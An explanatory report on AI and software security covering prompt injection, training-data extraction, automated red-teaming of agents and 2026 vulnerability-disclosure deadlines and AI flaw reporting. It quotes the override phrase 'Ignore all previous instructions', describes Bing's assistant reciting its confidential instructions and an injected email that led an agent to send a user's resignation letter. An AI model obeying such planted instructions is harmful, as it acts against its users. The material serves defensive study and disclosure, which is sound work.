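The same study found that the repetition attack also made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro depart from its task in 44% of attempts, even though Google released the model after the attack was published in 2023. Very little of the resulting text was memorised, and the team identified only 23 training documents in it. Divergence does little harm to privacy if the model rarely reproduces training data afterwards.

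### Five ways to patch a model

The maker of a model can't usually find a faulty line and correct it, but there are several other options. The times below are rough and assume that the maker already understands the attack:

| Patch | Time needed | What it leaves in place | Effect on downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter inputs or outputs | Hours or days | The model is unchanged, and a differently worded attack may pass | None, unless whoever runs the copy installs the filter |
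| Train the model further | Days to months | Much of what it learned before, and weaknesses to new attacks | Only in new copies, and users can train the change away |
| Retrain from scratch | Months | Anything whose cause is still in the new data or method | Only if users replace their old copies |
| Limit what the model may access | Hours to weeks | The model can still make the mistake, but with less damage | None, unless whoever runs the copy sets the limits |
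| Withdraw the model | Minutes or hours | Nothing on the maker's service | None on existing copies |

A filter that looks for repeated words in the request stops only the "poem" attack. Comparing each answer with the training data would also stop many exploits nobody has thought of yet, because it detects leaked text however the attacker obtained it. But this filter would miss a passage with a few words changed, and it could block an answer that quotes a software licence for a good reason.

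The experiments on fine-tuning show the limits of further training. When a model's weights are public, reversing that training doesn't require the maker's service. Llama 2 Chat, a downloadable aligned model, produced no memorised text in the test with 1,000 random prompts. After fine-tuning on passages extracted from ChatGPT, 1.4% of the largest version's output was memorised. The rate for the corresponding unaligned model was 4.1%, so some of the protection seems to have survived, at least against such a cheap attack.

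Retraining is the most thorough option in principle, because a model can't reproduce a document it wasn't trained on. But removing private documents requires finding them first, and less drastic changes to the data may not help much. Developers often remove duplicates because models are more likely to memorise repeated text. The 2023 study compared two sizes of the open model Pythia, each trained with and without this step. Removing duplicates reduced the estimated number of memorised passages by about 5% in the smaller model and hardly changed it in the larger one. The researchers attribute this to duplicates that the cleaning had missed.

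Developers can limit a model's access to private data simply by keeping medical records out of its training data, or by not connecting it to an email account. Withdrawing a hosted model is the most certain way to stop it from leaking data, but all its users lose the product. Withdrawing a downloadable model doesn't remove the copies people already have. Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, stayed in circulation after Runway removed the original.

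### Twenty-two months of "Ignore all previous instructions"

The memorised text stayed hidden until somebody found a way to extract it, whereas people in the field have known about prompt injection for years. In prompt injection, someone puts instructions into text that a model reads, so that the model follows them instead of doing what its user or developer wants.

A developer who builds a product on a language model usually starts with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "You are a translator". The software adds the user's message to it, and the model receives both as one sequence of tokens. If the message contains an instruction, nothing forces the model to translate it rather than follow it. A website can reliably fix the similar flaw in its database queries by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, but a language model has no such separate channel.

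For 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" would break any system prompt on OpenAI's leading models, according to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025). People on X used similar phrases to expose automated accounts, for example by telling them to draw a horse in text characters. When asked what was at the beginning of its document, Microsoft's Bing assistant replied that its instructions were confidential and then recited them.

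The figure of 22 months is approximate. It runs from a press account of the first attacks to a press account of OpenAI's defence, and the paper reports no tests from the time in between. The paper also states in one place that the phrase bypassed ChatGPT's protections for all 22 months, which is impossible because ChatGPT was only 20 months old in July 2024. Even so, the rough count shows that a flaw can be public, simple and widely mocked for well over a year without a general repair. Because this flaw was already public, the length of time measures how hard it was to fix rather than how well it was hidden.

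OpenAI's July 2024 defence, the "instruction hierarchy", trains a model to put the developer's instructions ahead of conflicting ones from less trusted sources. Williams-King and colleagues note that attackers could still get models to confuse the two afterwards. They compare the problem to memory errors in the programming languages C and C++, which can let an attacker's data control the program. Decades of defences did little to stop those attacks, and the lasting solution was to use languages that prevent such errors. They expect attackers to keep winning against language models until developers find a comparably basic change, partly because a new attack takes far fewer resources than a new defence.

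### Can anyone fix prompt injection completely?

The flaw became more serious when companies began to sell agents, models that can click, type and send messages on a user's behalf. Instead of talking to the model, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that it will read. OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers soon showed they could manipulate it with a few words in a Google Doc. The browser company Brave warned that all browsers of this kind were vulnerable.

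OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) stated that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained a language model to attack its own agent. The attacking model proposed a hidden instruction, received the agent's reasoning and response from a simulation, and revised the instruction several times. In one case it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation. OpenAI trained the agent to resist such attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users.

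Outside experts have been no more optimistic about a complete solution. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security non-profit, calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. *AI Agent Security Hits Its Reckoning* (Tech Times, 2026) describes an OWASP report from the same month, June 2026, which attributes the flaw to the way language models read text.

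An attacker who keeps trying can be much more likely to succeed than one who tries once. VentureBeat quotes results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. In one setting without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and after 200 attempts the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. With safeguards, the attacker still succeeded in 57.1% of cases after 200 attempts. If the attempts without safeguards had been independent, the success rate would have reached 86% after only ten. Some targets must therefore be much harder to attack than others, and repetition helps less against those.

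Further training has since brought large improvements. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacking model, which found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. An early version found attacks that imitated the target model's reasoning. These could succeed at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained against the attacking model. OpenAI also reports that it kept finding new attacks that broke existing models as it scaled up this training.

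OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of the company's automated attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Failures fell from about one in 27 attacks to one in 480. At the new rate, an attacker who could make a thousand independent attempts would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

Testing with the company's own attacks may also overstate Astra's robustness, because Astra had trained against the same kind of attacker. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. Given 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks date from April 2026 or earlier, so nobody had designed them for Astra. A newly trained attacker might do better, as happened with KataGo.

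For this reason, companies that sell agents also limit what the agents can do. When Atlas came out, OpenAI offered one mode in which the agent works without the user's passwords and another that requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI also advises users to check each request to confirm a purchase or an email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that software outside the model check every action against the user's permissions, and that a person approve payments and deletions. An agent that can read email but not send it may still be misled by a malicious message, but it can't send the resignation letter.

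## The 90-day disclosure deadline and its shortening in 2026

The researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT gave OpenAI the customary 90 days before publishing. In November 2026, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines. Their main reason was that AI models had made it more likely that someone else would find the same flaw during the wait.

### The bargain behind a fixed date

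The usual 90-day deadline is a compromise between publishing a vulnerability immediately and waiting until the maker is ready. Immediate publication gives attackers the details before there is a fix, but the maker may take years if the finder waits, because a flaw that nobody else seems to know about rarely feels urgent. With a deadline, the details come out on a known date even if the maker hasn't finished the repair.

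*A guide for PHP project maintainers* (PHP Foundation, 2026) calls a private report "a head start" and says that open-source maintainers, rather than the finder, decide the timeline.

The compromise protects users only while the flaw stays secret. If an attacker finds it on day 20 and the maker takes all 90 days to fix it, users are exposed for 70 days without warning. Lbath and colleagues note that the custom is based on the assumption that discoveries are rare, so someone else is unlikely to find the same flaw before the maker fixes it.

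### What a private stockpile revealed

The best-known estimate of how often someone else finds the same vulnerability comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017). Ablon and Bogart worked at RAND, an American research organisation, and wanted to inform a debate about whether governments should report the vulnerabilities they find or keep them for spying. A private research group, which they call BUSBY, gave them data on 207 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities (ones with no public fix) from 2002 to 2016. The slides for a joint talk, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017), describe the group as a proxy for a nation-state.

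For 127 of these exploits, Ablon and Bogart knew when BUSBY had found the vulnerability and whether it had since become public. Like the researchers who studied Python packages, they used a Kaplan–Meier curve. But BUSBY's records included vulnerabilities that were not yet public, so their curve could also account for flaws that were still hidden.

A quarter of the vulnerabilities became public within 1.5 years of BUSBY finding them, and half within about five years, but a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years. The mean time to disclosure was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. Many of the vulnerabilities were still secret when the study ended, so the study used an exponential curve to estimate the mean. The mean doesn't include the time each flaw had been in the code before BUSBY found it.

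Ablon and Bogart then imagined an owner who checks the stockpile once a year and discards the vulnerabilities that have become public. In the median year, the owner would discard 5.76% of the stockpile. People usually quote this figure as 5.7% and describe it as the chance that somebody else finds a given vulnerability within a year.

The median yearly figure of 5.7% doesn't fit well with the mean of 6.9 years. Under the exponential model, that mean implies that 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or 13.5%, of exploits become public in the first year. Part of the difference arises because the yearly figure includes exploits whose status was unknown and ones that a routine code change had disabled, while the survival analysis leaves these out. A median also gives little weight to years when many exploits became public, and the yearly figures had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. The true risk in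 BUSBY's data may therefore have been higher than the commonly quoted 5.7%.

Logan Brown, the head of a company that sells exploits, said that in his experience their average shelf life was closer to one year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

### Counting duplicate reports

For *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all rated high or critical, from the records of Chrome, Firefox, OpenSSL and Android. At least two finders had independently discovered 340 of them, or 12.7%. The share was 3.5% in OpenSSL, 10.8% in Chrome, 14.0% in Firefox and 21.9% in Android.

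The two studies differ partly because they looked at different people. The finders in the second study often looked for flaws in the same popular products to earn rewards, sometimes with the same tools. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups like BUSBY look for different vulnerabilities and use different methods.

The two studies also counted different events. RAND could record a rediscovery only if the second finder's discovery became public, while Herr and colleagues needed only a second private report to the maker. If a foreign intelligence service found one of BUSBY's vulnerabilities and kept quiet, RAND's data would not include it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government stockpiles worry most about this kind of secret rediscovery.

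The true rate was probably higher than 12.7%, because their count normally stops when the maker releases a fix. After that, a second finder has no reason to report the flaw. Records are also incomplete. In 2014, two teams found the serious OpenSSL flaw Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

Because of that cut-off, 12.7% is not really a yearly rate. In Chrome, 6.9% of the vulnerabilities had a second report within a month of the first, and 10.2% had one within a year. At the first month's pace, about 58% would have had one within a year.

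### From a yearly rate to a deadline

If the chance of rediscovery is r per year and constant, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within d days is

1 − (1 − r)^(d/365)

The table compares the usual RAND figure, the rate implied by RAND's mean lifetime, and an assumed rate of 50% for a world in which many people search the same code with similar AI models:

| Rediscovered per year | Within 30 days | Within 45 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
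|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 13.5% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50% (assumed) | 5.5% | 8.2% | 11% | 16% |

If the chance that someone else finds a flaw is 5.7% a year, a 90-day wait carries a small risk for any single flaw, and shortening it to 30 days reduces that risk by less than one percentage point. If the chance is 50% a year, someone else finds roughly one flaw in six before the 90 days are over.

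The calculation probably overestimates what a shorter deadline can prevent. In Chrome, about two thirds of the second reports in the first year came within the first month. If rediscoveries cluster like that, most happen before even a 30-day deadline expires.

Nobody seems to have measured how often flaws were rediscovered in 2026. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports more rediscovery as models improve but gives no number. The clearest example involves PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. According to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and attackers tried to use it before the embargo ended. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that the security company Calif found one PHP flaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that another company, Wiz, independently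 found the same flaw and a second one. A single famous case is weak evidence about the average flaw. Even so, Linux developers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as public.

### The rules announced in November 2026

| | Project Zero | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | None |
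| Extra time after a fix | None | 30 days before full technical details | No fixed period |
| If attackers are already using the flaw | A separate Google policy applies | 7 days | May publish without consent |

Project Zero shortened its disclosure timeline on 13 November. Since 2021 it had given makers up to 90 days to release a fix and users another 30 days to install it before publishing the details of a flaw. A company that released a fix on day 80 could expect the details to stay private until day 110. Project Zero now publishes them on day 90, which leaves users ten days to install the fix.

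Silvanovich, who announced the change, argues that the extra 30 days no longer protect anyone, because attackers with a language model can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. Project Zero also now finds several vulnerabilities a week in programs where it used to find a few a year, and it could no longer negotiate with the maker over each one, so it dropped most special cases. It will still track whether the maker has fixed a flaw, but this no longer affects when it publishes.

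Exceptions still apply when attackers are already using the flaw, somebody else has already published it, or the maker asks for publication. Project Zero also occasionally gives hardware makers more time, as it did with Spectre and Meltdown.

Three days later, Anthropic also shortened its 90-day deadline. It argues that the 90-day period was based on two assumptions that no longer hold, that people write fixes at human speed and that a second discovery of the same flaw is unlikely. It will negotiate a different date for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. The deadlines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

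The two organisations disagree about how much severity should matter. Anthropic allows more time for less serious flaws. Silvanovich objects that severity affects how much damage an attacker can do with a flaw, but not how likely the attacker is to find it. They also disagree about the period after a fix, which Anthropic shortened from 45 days to 30 but did not abolish.

Anthropic had not always enforced its old deadline, which shows that a finder may not follow the deadline it states. In November, some serious vulnerabilities that it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

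OpenAI sets no disclosure deadline. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it normally publishes only when the maker agrees. It may publish without consent if, for example, there is credible evidence of attacks, or the maker is unreachable or has not made a proper effort. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), which announced the policy, said that more capable AI systems would make such reporting necessary. This approach suits a cooperative maker that needs more time, but it gives a slow one no fixed date to meet.

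After two months of work on the PHP flaws, OpenAI also proposed a plan for handling critical flaws in widely used software, according to Zorz. Maintainers and researchers would first build a fix and use AI models to look for ways around it. They would then tell selected companies that need time to prepare, and later governments and a wider group of distributors and operators, with the maintainers deciding who is told what. They would publish guidance once the fix is out. OpenAI has asked for advice on how long the process should take. Each additional group that is told makes a leak more likely, as the companies that kept Spectre secret discovered.

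### Have fixes become faster?

A shorter deadline works only if makers can meet it. Lbath and colleagues examined public records and found that the CVE catalogue gained 89,749 records in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The share of records rated high or critical grew from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. Only 2 to 3% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, but most records don't name any tool.

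The time from report to fix hardly changed. The Zero Day Initiative, a large programme that buys vulnerabilities and reports them to the makers of the affected products, allows 120 days for a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, the median time to fix, counting only fixed flaws, was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter's median of 148 days would be the highest on record, but it covers only six weeks and 28 fixes. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system.

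Chrome's developers reduced their median time to fix bugs reported by outsiders from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 in 2026. For reports that name an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. Those reports may be clearer, include a proposed fix, or describe easier bugs.

At these speeds, a 30-day deadline would often expose users to a published flaw with no fix. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a second discovery before the fix is as bad as publication without one. Suppose also that the maker always uses all the time allowed and never misses the 90-day deadline. Let m be the share of flaws that it would fail to fix within 30 days, and let R₃₀ and R₉₀ be the chances of rediscovery within 30 and 90 days. The two deadlines are then equally good when

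m + (1 − m)R₃₀ = R₉₀, so m = (R₉₀ − R₃₀) / (1 − R₃₀)

The shorter deadline does more harm than good if the maker misses it for more than a share m of reports. With rediscovery at 50% a year, m is about 11%, and at 5.7% a year it is 1%. Chrome's median time for outside reports is above 30 days, so at its present pace it would miss the shorter deadline for more than half of them.

This comparison overstates the case for the short deadline, because a second finder may be another researcher who also reports the flaw, whereas publication informs every attacker. But publication lets users protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature. A deadline is also meant to get makers to fix flaws faster. The Zero Day Initiative's median has stayed just below its own limit for a decade, which suggests that many makers finish when they have to. This gives some support for a shorter limit,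 but it doesn't prove that the same makers could finish in a quarter of the time.

### What attackers do with a fix

Project Zero's decision to end the extra 30 days rests on the view that attackers can quickly turn a fix into an attack, and demonstrations support this. Claude Mythos Preview wrote attacks on web browsers within hours of seeing the public fixes. GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, developed attacks against six releases of Firefox using only information that was public at the time.

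Lbath and colleagues found no such change in the records of real attacks. The US agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. For those it listed within 90 days of the CVE record, the median delay between record and listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24 and 30% were listed on or before the day of the record, with no trend. Attackers may not be using the new models much yet, or the catalogue may not capture the attacks that use them.

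The security company Mandiant measured from the fix instead and found a much larger change. In 2018 and 2019, the first observed attack came an average of 63 days after the fix. By 2023 the average had fallen to 5 days, and in 2025 the first attack came about seven days before the fix. Most of that fall happened before AI models were finding vulnerabilities in real software, so the case against a long quiet period after a fix was already fairly strong.

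Users have not kept up with either measure. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable computers in which half had the fix after 27 days if the program updated itself silently, and after 41 days if people had to install it themselves. In companies, a fix can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. When the details come out soon after the fix, many of these users still don't have it. If attackers can already work out the flaw from the fix, keeping the details private does little to protect these users, and only faster installation will help.

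### Thousands of reports, few fixes

Whether makers fix a flaw at all seems to depend heavily on how they hear about it. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes, including the AI systems Big Sleep, FuzzingBrain and XBOW:

| How the reports arrive | Programme | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the project's normal workflow | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| Selected reports to outside maintainers | Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 93% |
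| | Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 58% |
| Bulk reports to outside maintainers | Syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| | OpenAI's Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
| | Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
| | XBOW | 1,060 | 12% |

The low rate for bulk reports predates language models, since Syzbot is a conventional automated tester and its figures here end in 2023. Some of the newer programmes had sent many of their reports only recently, so their shares may still rise. The programmes also cover different software, and their findings differ in severity and reliability, so the way a report arrives can't explain the whole difference.

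Checking reports before they reach maintainers may help, but it doesn't remove the backlog. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announced that programme, promised that security engineers would review the findings and acknowledged that maintainers already had more reports to sort through with the same time and resources. By November, maintainers had fixed about a quarter. Of the Anthropic reports that a security firm had reviewed, 1,407 were still unfixed.

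A deadline puts pressure on a company that could fix a flaw but has other priorities. It helps much less when the maintainer is a volunteer with 200 reports and a few free evenings. The PHP Foundation tells maintainers to expect a single report to take several sittings. If finders published every flaw still unfixed after 30 days, many small projects would have a public list of their open flaws.

### Objections and replies

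The companies that Project Zero reports to most often raised a similar worry about users when it consulted them. They also feared that their engineers would fix the flaws with the nearest deadlines before more serious ones, and that a company that couldn't meet a deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich accepts that an immediate change could do harm, so the deadline will fall in steps over about 14 months. She advises companies to prepare defences that work without a fix, such as temporarily disabling part of a program, because an attacker may find the next flaw before any researcher does.

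In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) objects more broadly, on behalf of the Linux company Red Hat, that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process based on people and trust. The software company JFrog, which worked with OpenAI on vulnerabilities in its own products, takes the opposite view and calls a flaw that a maker leaves unfixed for weeks "a gift to attackers".

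Fixing flaws quickly can also break things. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages at Microsoft, Apple, the bank JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies, all within about a week in November 2026. Press reports suggested that the rush to install fixes was partly to blame, though this does not establish the cause of each outage. Hurried fixes can also leave the flaw in place. One study cited by Lbath and colleagues, from before AI models added to the pressure, found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes had not fully removed the vulnerability.

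Anthropic replies that models can help write fixes as well as find flaws. It promises to send guidance with every report, to include a proposed fix where possible, and to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending a large batch. The evidence for this is strongest when people search their own code. Lbath and colleagues report that three companies released many times more fixes after scanning their own software. In a pipeline that OpenAI runs for selected partners, engineers later had to withdraw only 0.53% of the fixes. Volunteer maintainers still have to test and release the fixes they receive, even when a model wrote them.

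It isn't clear how many reports they will have to handle when the shorter deadlines begin. On 9 November, The Register reported that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs that the surge in AI-prompted fixes had peaked. Four days later, the number of vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000.

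## Where flaws in AI models are reported

A disclosure deadline runs from when the maker receives a report. Somebody who finds a flaw in Firefox can easily find out where to report it to the maker, but somebody who finds a flaw shared by chatbots from three companies has to contact each company separately, and some may not accept the report.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to deal with this problem. They first examined 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even more did not know about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Of the 12 systems, three let people report anonymously, nine allow public disclosure, and eight share reports or coordinate with other organisations. Their reporting forms have between 7 and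 53 fields. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

### One flaw, five forms

Suppose a researcher discovers that a sentence hidden in a web page can make the assistants of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI send a user's home address to a stranger. The researcher wants to tell all three companies. The researcher should also report the flaw to CERT/CC, in case it affects other companies' models, and to AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities.

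| Form | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Vulnerabilities |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI's security form | 4 | 7 | No | Vulnerabilities |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Vulnerabilities |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | No | Vulnerabilities and hazards |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | All flaws and incidents |

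The five separate forms have 36 or 37 required fields between them, many of which collect the same information in different ways, but they can still omit details the recipient needs. To repair a flaw, a developer has to know the model's version, how the researcher accessed it (such as through a website or another company's product) and sometimes the country, because laws differ. Most forms collect only the model's name. Of the 12 systems' operators, only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, which determines how urgent it is.

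The researcher would have more trouble reporting the chatbot that recommends ten times the right dose when a question mixes two units. That error involves no attacker, and if it has not yet hurt anyone, none of the four developers' forms in the survey covers it. AVID would accept the report but can't repair the model.

With FLARE-AI, the researcher first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. For the hidden sentence, only the second answer is yes, so the form adds questions about attackers that it would leave out for the dosing error. After the researcher names the affected models, the system suggests their developers as recipients, along with coordinators and databases. It then sends the chosen recipients one report in a format that their software can read. The researcher can also download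 the report and send it privately, and by default FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

Organisations that receive a report still decide whether the flaw is in scope and what to do about it. Sending details of an unfixed flaw to many organisations also makes a leak more likely, as happened with Spectre. Security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found, and pointed out confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

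### Flaws that come and go

A software company usually starts by trying to reproduce the reported failure. Suppose the hidden sentence causes the failure in 20% of attempts on one company's assistant and in 2% on another's. An employee who tries it ten times has an 11% chance of seeing no failure at the first company and an 82% chance at the second. The second company may well close the report as impossible to reproduce.

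*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, recommends that reports of bad model output include how often it appears. Frequency also matters when a company tests its repair. If 300 independent attempts produce no failure, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that repairs to machine learning systems often fix only part of a vulnerability, and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. It recommends that disclosures emphasise mitigations more, which limit the damage while the flaw remains. In the example, one mitigation would be to require the user's approval before the assistant sends personal information.

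This makes users and their security teams responsible for more decisions, so CSET wants disclosures to inform them as well as the maker. It also wants more disclosures to include working attacks, because many systems adapt to their users and trying the attack may be the only way to tell whether a particular copy is vulnerable.

The drawback of public disclosure is that attackers can read it too. CSET was less worried about this because attacks on machine learning often failed and had caused less disruption in the real world than in laboratories. Those reasons are less reassuring now that language models can read and act on email, and some prompt injections have succeeded in nearly every attempt.

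### Should a model get a CVE number?

Flaws in the code of machine learning libraries such as TensorFlow already receive CVE numbers. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, by Spring and three co-authors at Carnegie Mellon University, examines what would happen if flaws in training algorithms and trained models received them too.

Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights in small steps that reduce its errors, has been cited as an example of a flawed algorithm. CERT/CC had published a note warning that an attacker could make classifiers trained this way give wrong answers. Under the CVE rules of the time, the flaw seemed to need a single CVE number covering every system trained with gradient descent, because nobody knew a secure way to use the method.

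The severity score was 10.0, the maximum, because it reflects the worst case that is reasonably possible and gradient descent is used in cars. Nobody owns gradient descent, so it was unclear who would be responsible for a fix. Some analysts at CERT/CC thought the flaw was a general type of weakness rather than a vulnerability. They also pointed out that many organisations require their staff to promptly fix every vulnerability with a CVE number, which would be impossible here.

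For trained models, the example was a T-shirt pattern that hides the wearer from two popular person-detection programs. Giving these models a CVE number would allow more useful advice, such as switching to infrared cameras. But an attacker who knew a model's defences could fool every trained model known at the time. If trained models were given CVE numbers, every released machine learning system would therefore have an open CVE record, and nobody could say when it would close.

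The paper makes no final recommendation. Its best argument for CVE numbers is that they would bring these flaws to the attention of people who run the systems but don't read machine learning research. Its estimate was at most several hundred records a year for models, which now looks low given how many models Hugging Face hosts.

### How the CVE Program treats AI flaws

Under the CVE Program's 2024 rules, a flaw in an AI system can receive a CVE number if it affects security. The rules forbid numbering authorities to decide whether to assign a number based solely on the type of technology, and they recommend assigning one whether or not a fix exists. A way to get past a detection system normally doesn't qualify unless the product explicitly claims to detect that specific pattern. The program has since revised its rules, most recently in August 2026.

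A working group has been trying to clarify what this means for AI. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group was drafting a document in January 2025 and had a draft playbook by October. It told the Board that most issues arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. Keller's *No CVE, no problem*, a blog post from the security company Zafran, describes one of the group's early conclusions. A prompt injection that only gets past a filter would generally not receive a CVE number, but one that exposes personal data could. The hidden sentence in the example might therefore qualify.

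Whether a flaw gets a number depends largely on the product's maker, which often has the first right to assign one. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its maker's rules), hallucinations (made-up facts) and other problems with a model's behaviour, and generally assigns no numbers for flaws on its own servers. The "poem" attack on ChatGPT would probably have been excluded on both grounds. If a flaw is already public and the maker declines to assign a number, the 2024 rules require another body in the programme to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability.

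NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models generally should not receive CVE records. It argues that a model that leaks data or misclassifies a manipulated image is working as designed, and that the fault lies with the application that lets an attacker query it freely. A CVE record for the model would only document weaknesses that all models share. The one possible exception is a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, since that flaw belongs to a particular set of weights.

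Reporting flaws against the surrounding software rather than the model works well for PyTorch's loading flaws, which were in ordinary code, but less well for prompt injection. NVIDIA compares the model to a database and says the application should have checked the queries. But a language model, unlike a database, has no separate channel for commands, so the application's developer can limit the damage but can't remove the flaw. NVIDIA also describes CVE records as a way to track fixable weaknesses, whereas under the 2024 CVE rules, assigning a CVE number doesn't depend on a fix.

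Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the flaw. MITRE, which maintains a widely used list of weakness types, notes that common attacks on AI are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses that make them possible. For the "poem" attack, a catalogue could record either the repeated word or the memorised text that makes the attack possible.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* proposes a broader category for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope. The category would include the dosing error and many reports of bias, but only if the maker had defined what the model was for.

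The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts reports of flaws in AI models, but few have reached it. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public vulnerabilities in the database, all from 2022 and 2023. By contrast, the CVE catalogue held about 140,000 entries in August 2020, according to *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*.

### What AI companies accept

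*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. About 40% had a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

The policies were much more likely to accept flaws that resemble ordinary security problems:

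| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The wording of a report may therefore affect whether a company accepts it. A company that excludes prompt injection might still accept a report of the hidden sentence if the researcher describes it as unauthorised access to a user's address. The dosing error would probably count as harmful output or a hallucination, which companies exclude more often.

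Eight companies excluded flaws because they didn't see enough effect on security, and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Five cited problems that can't be reproduced reliably, and four considered the risk low. Two, including OpenAI, said some flaws can't be fixed directly. OpenAI argues that model safety problems often need extensive research and so don't suit a bug bounty.

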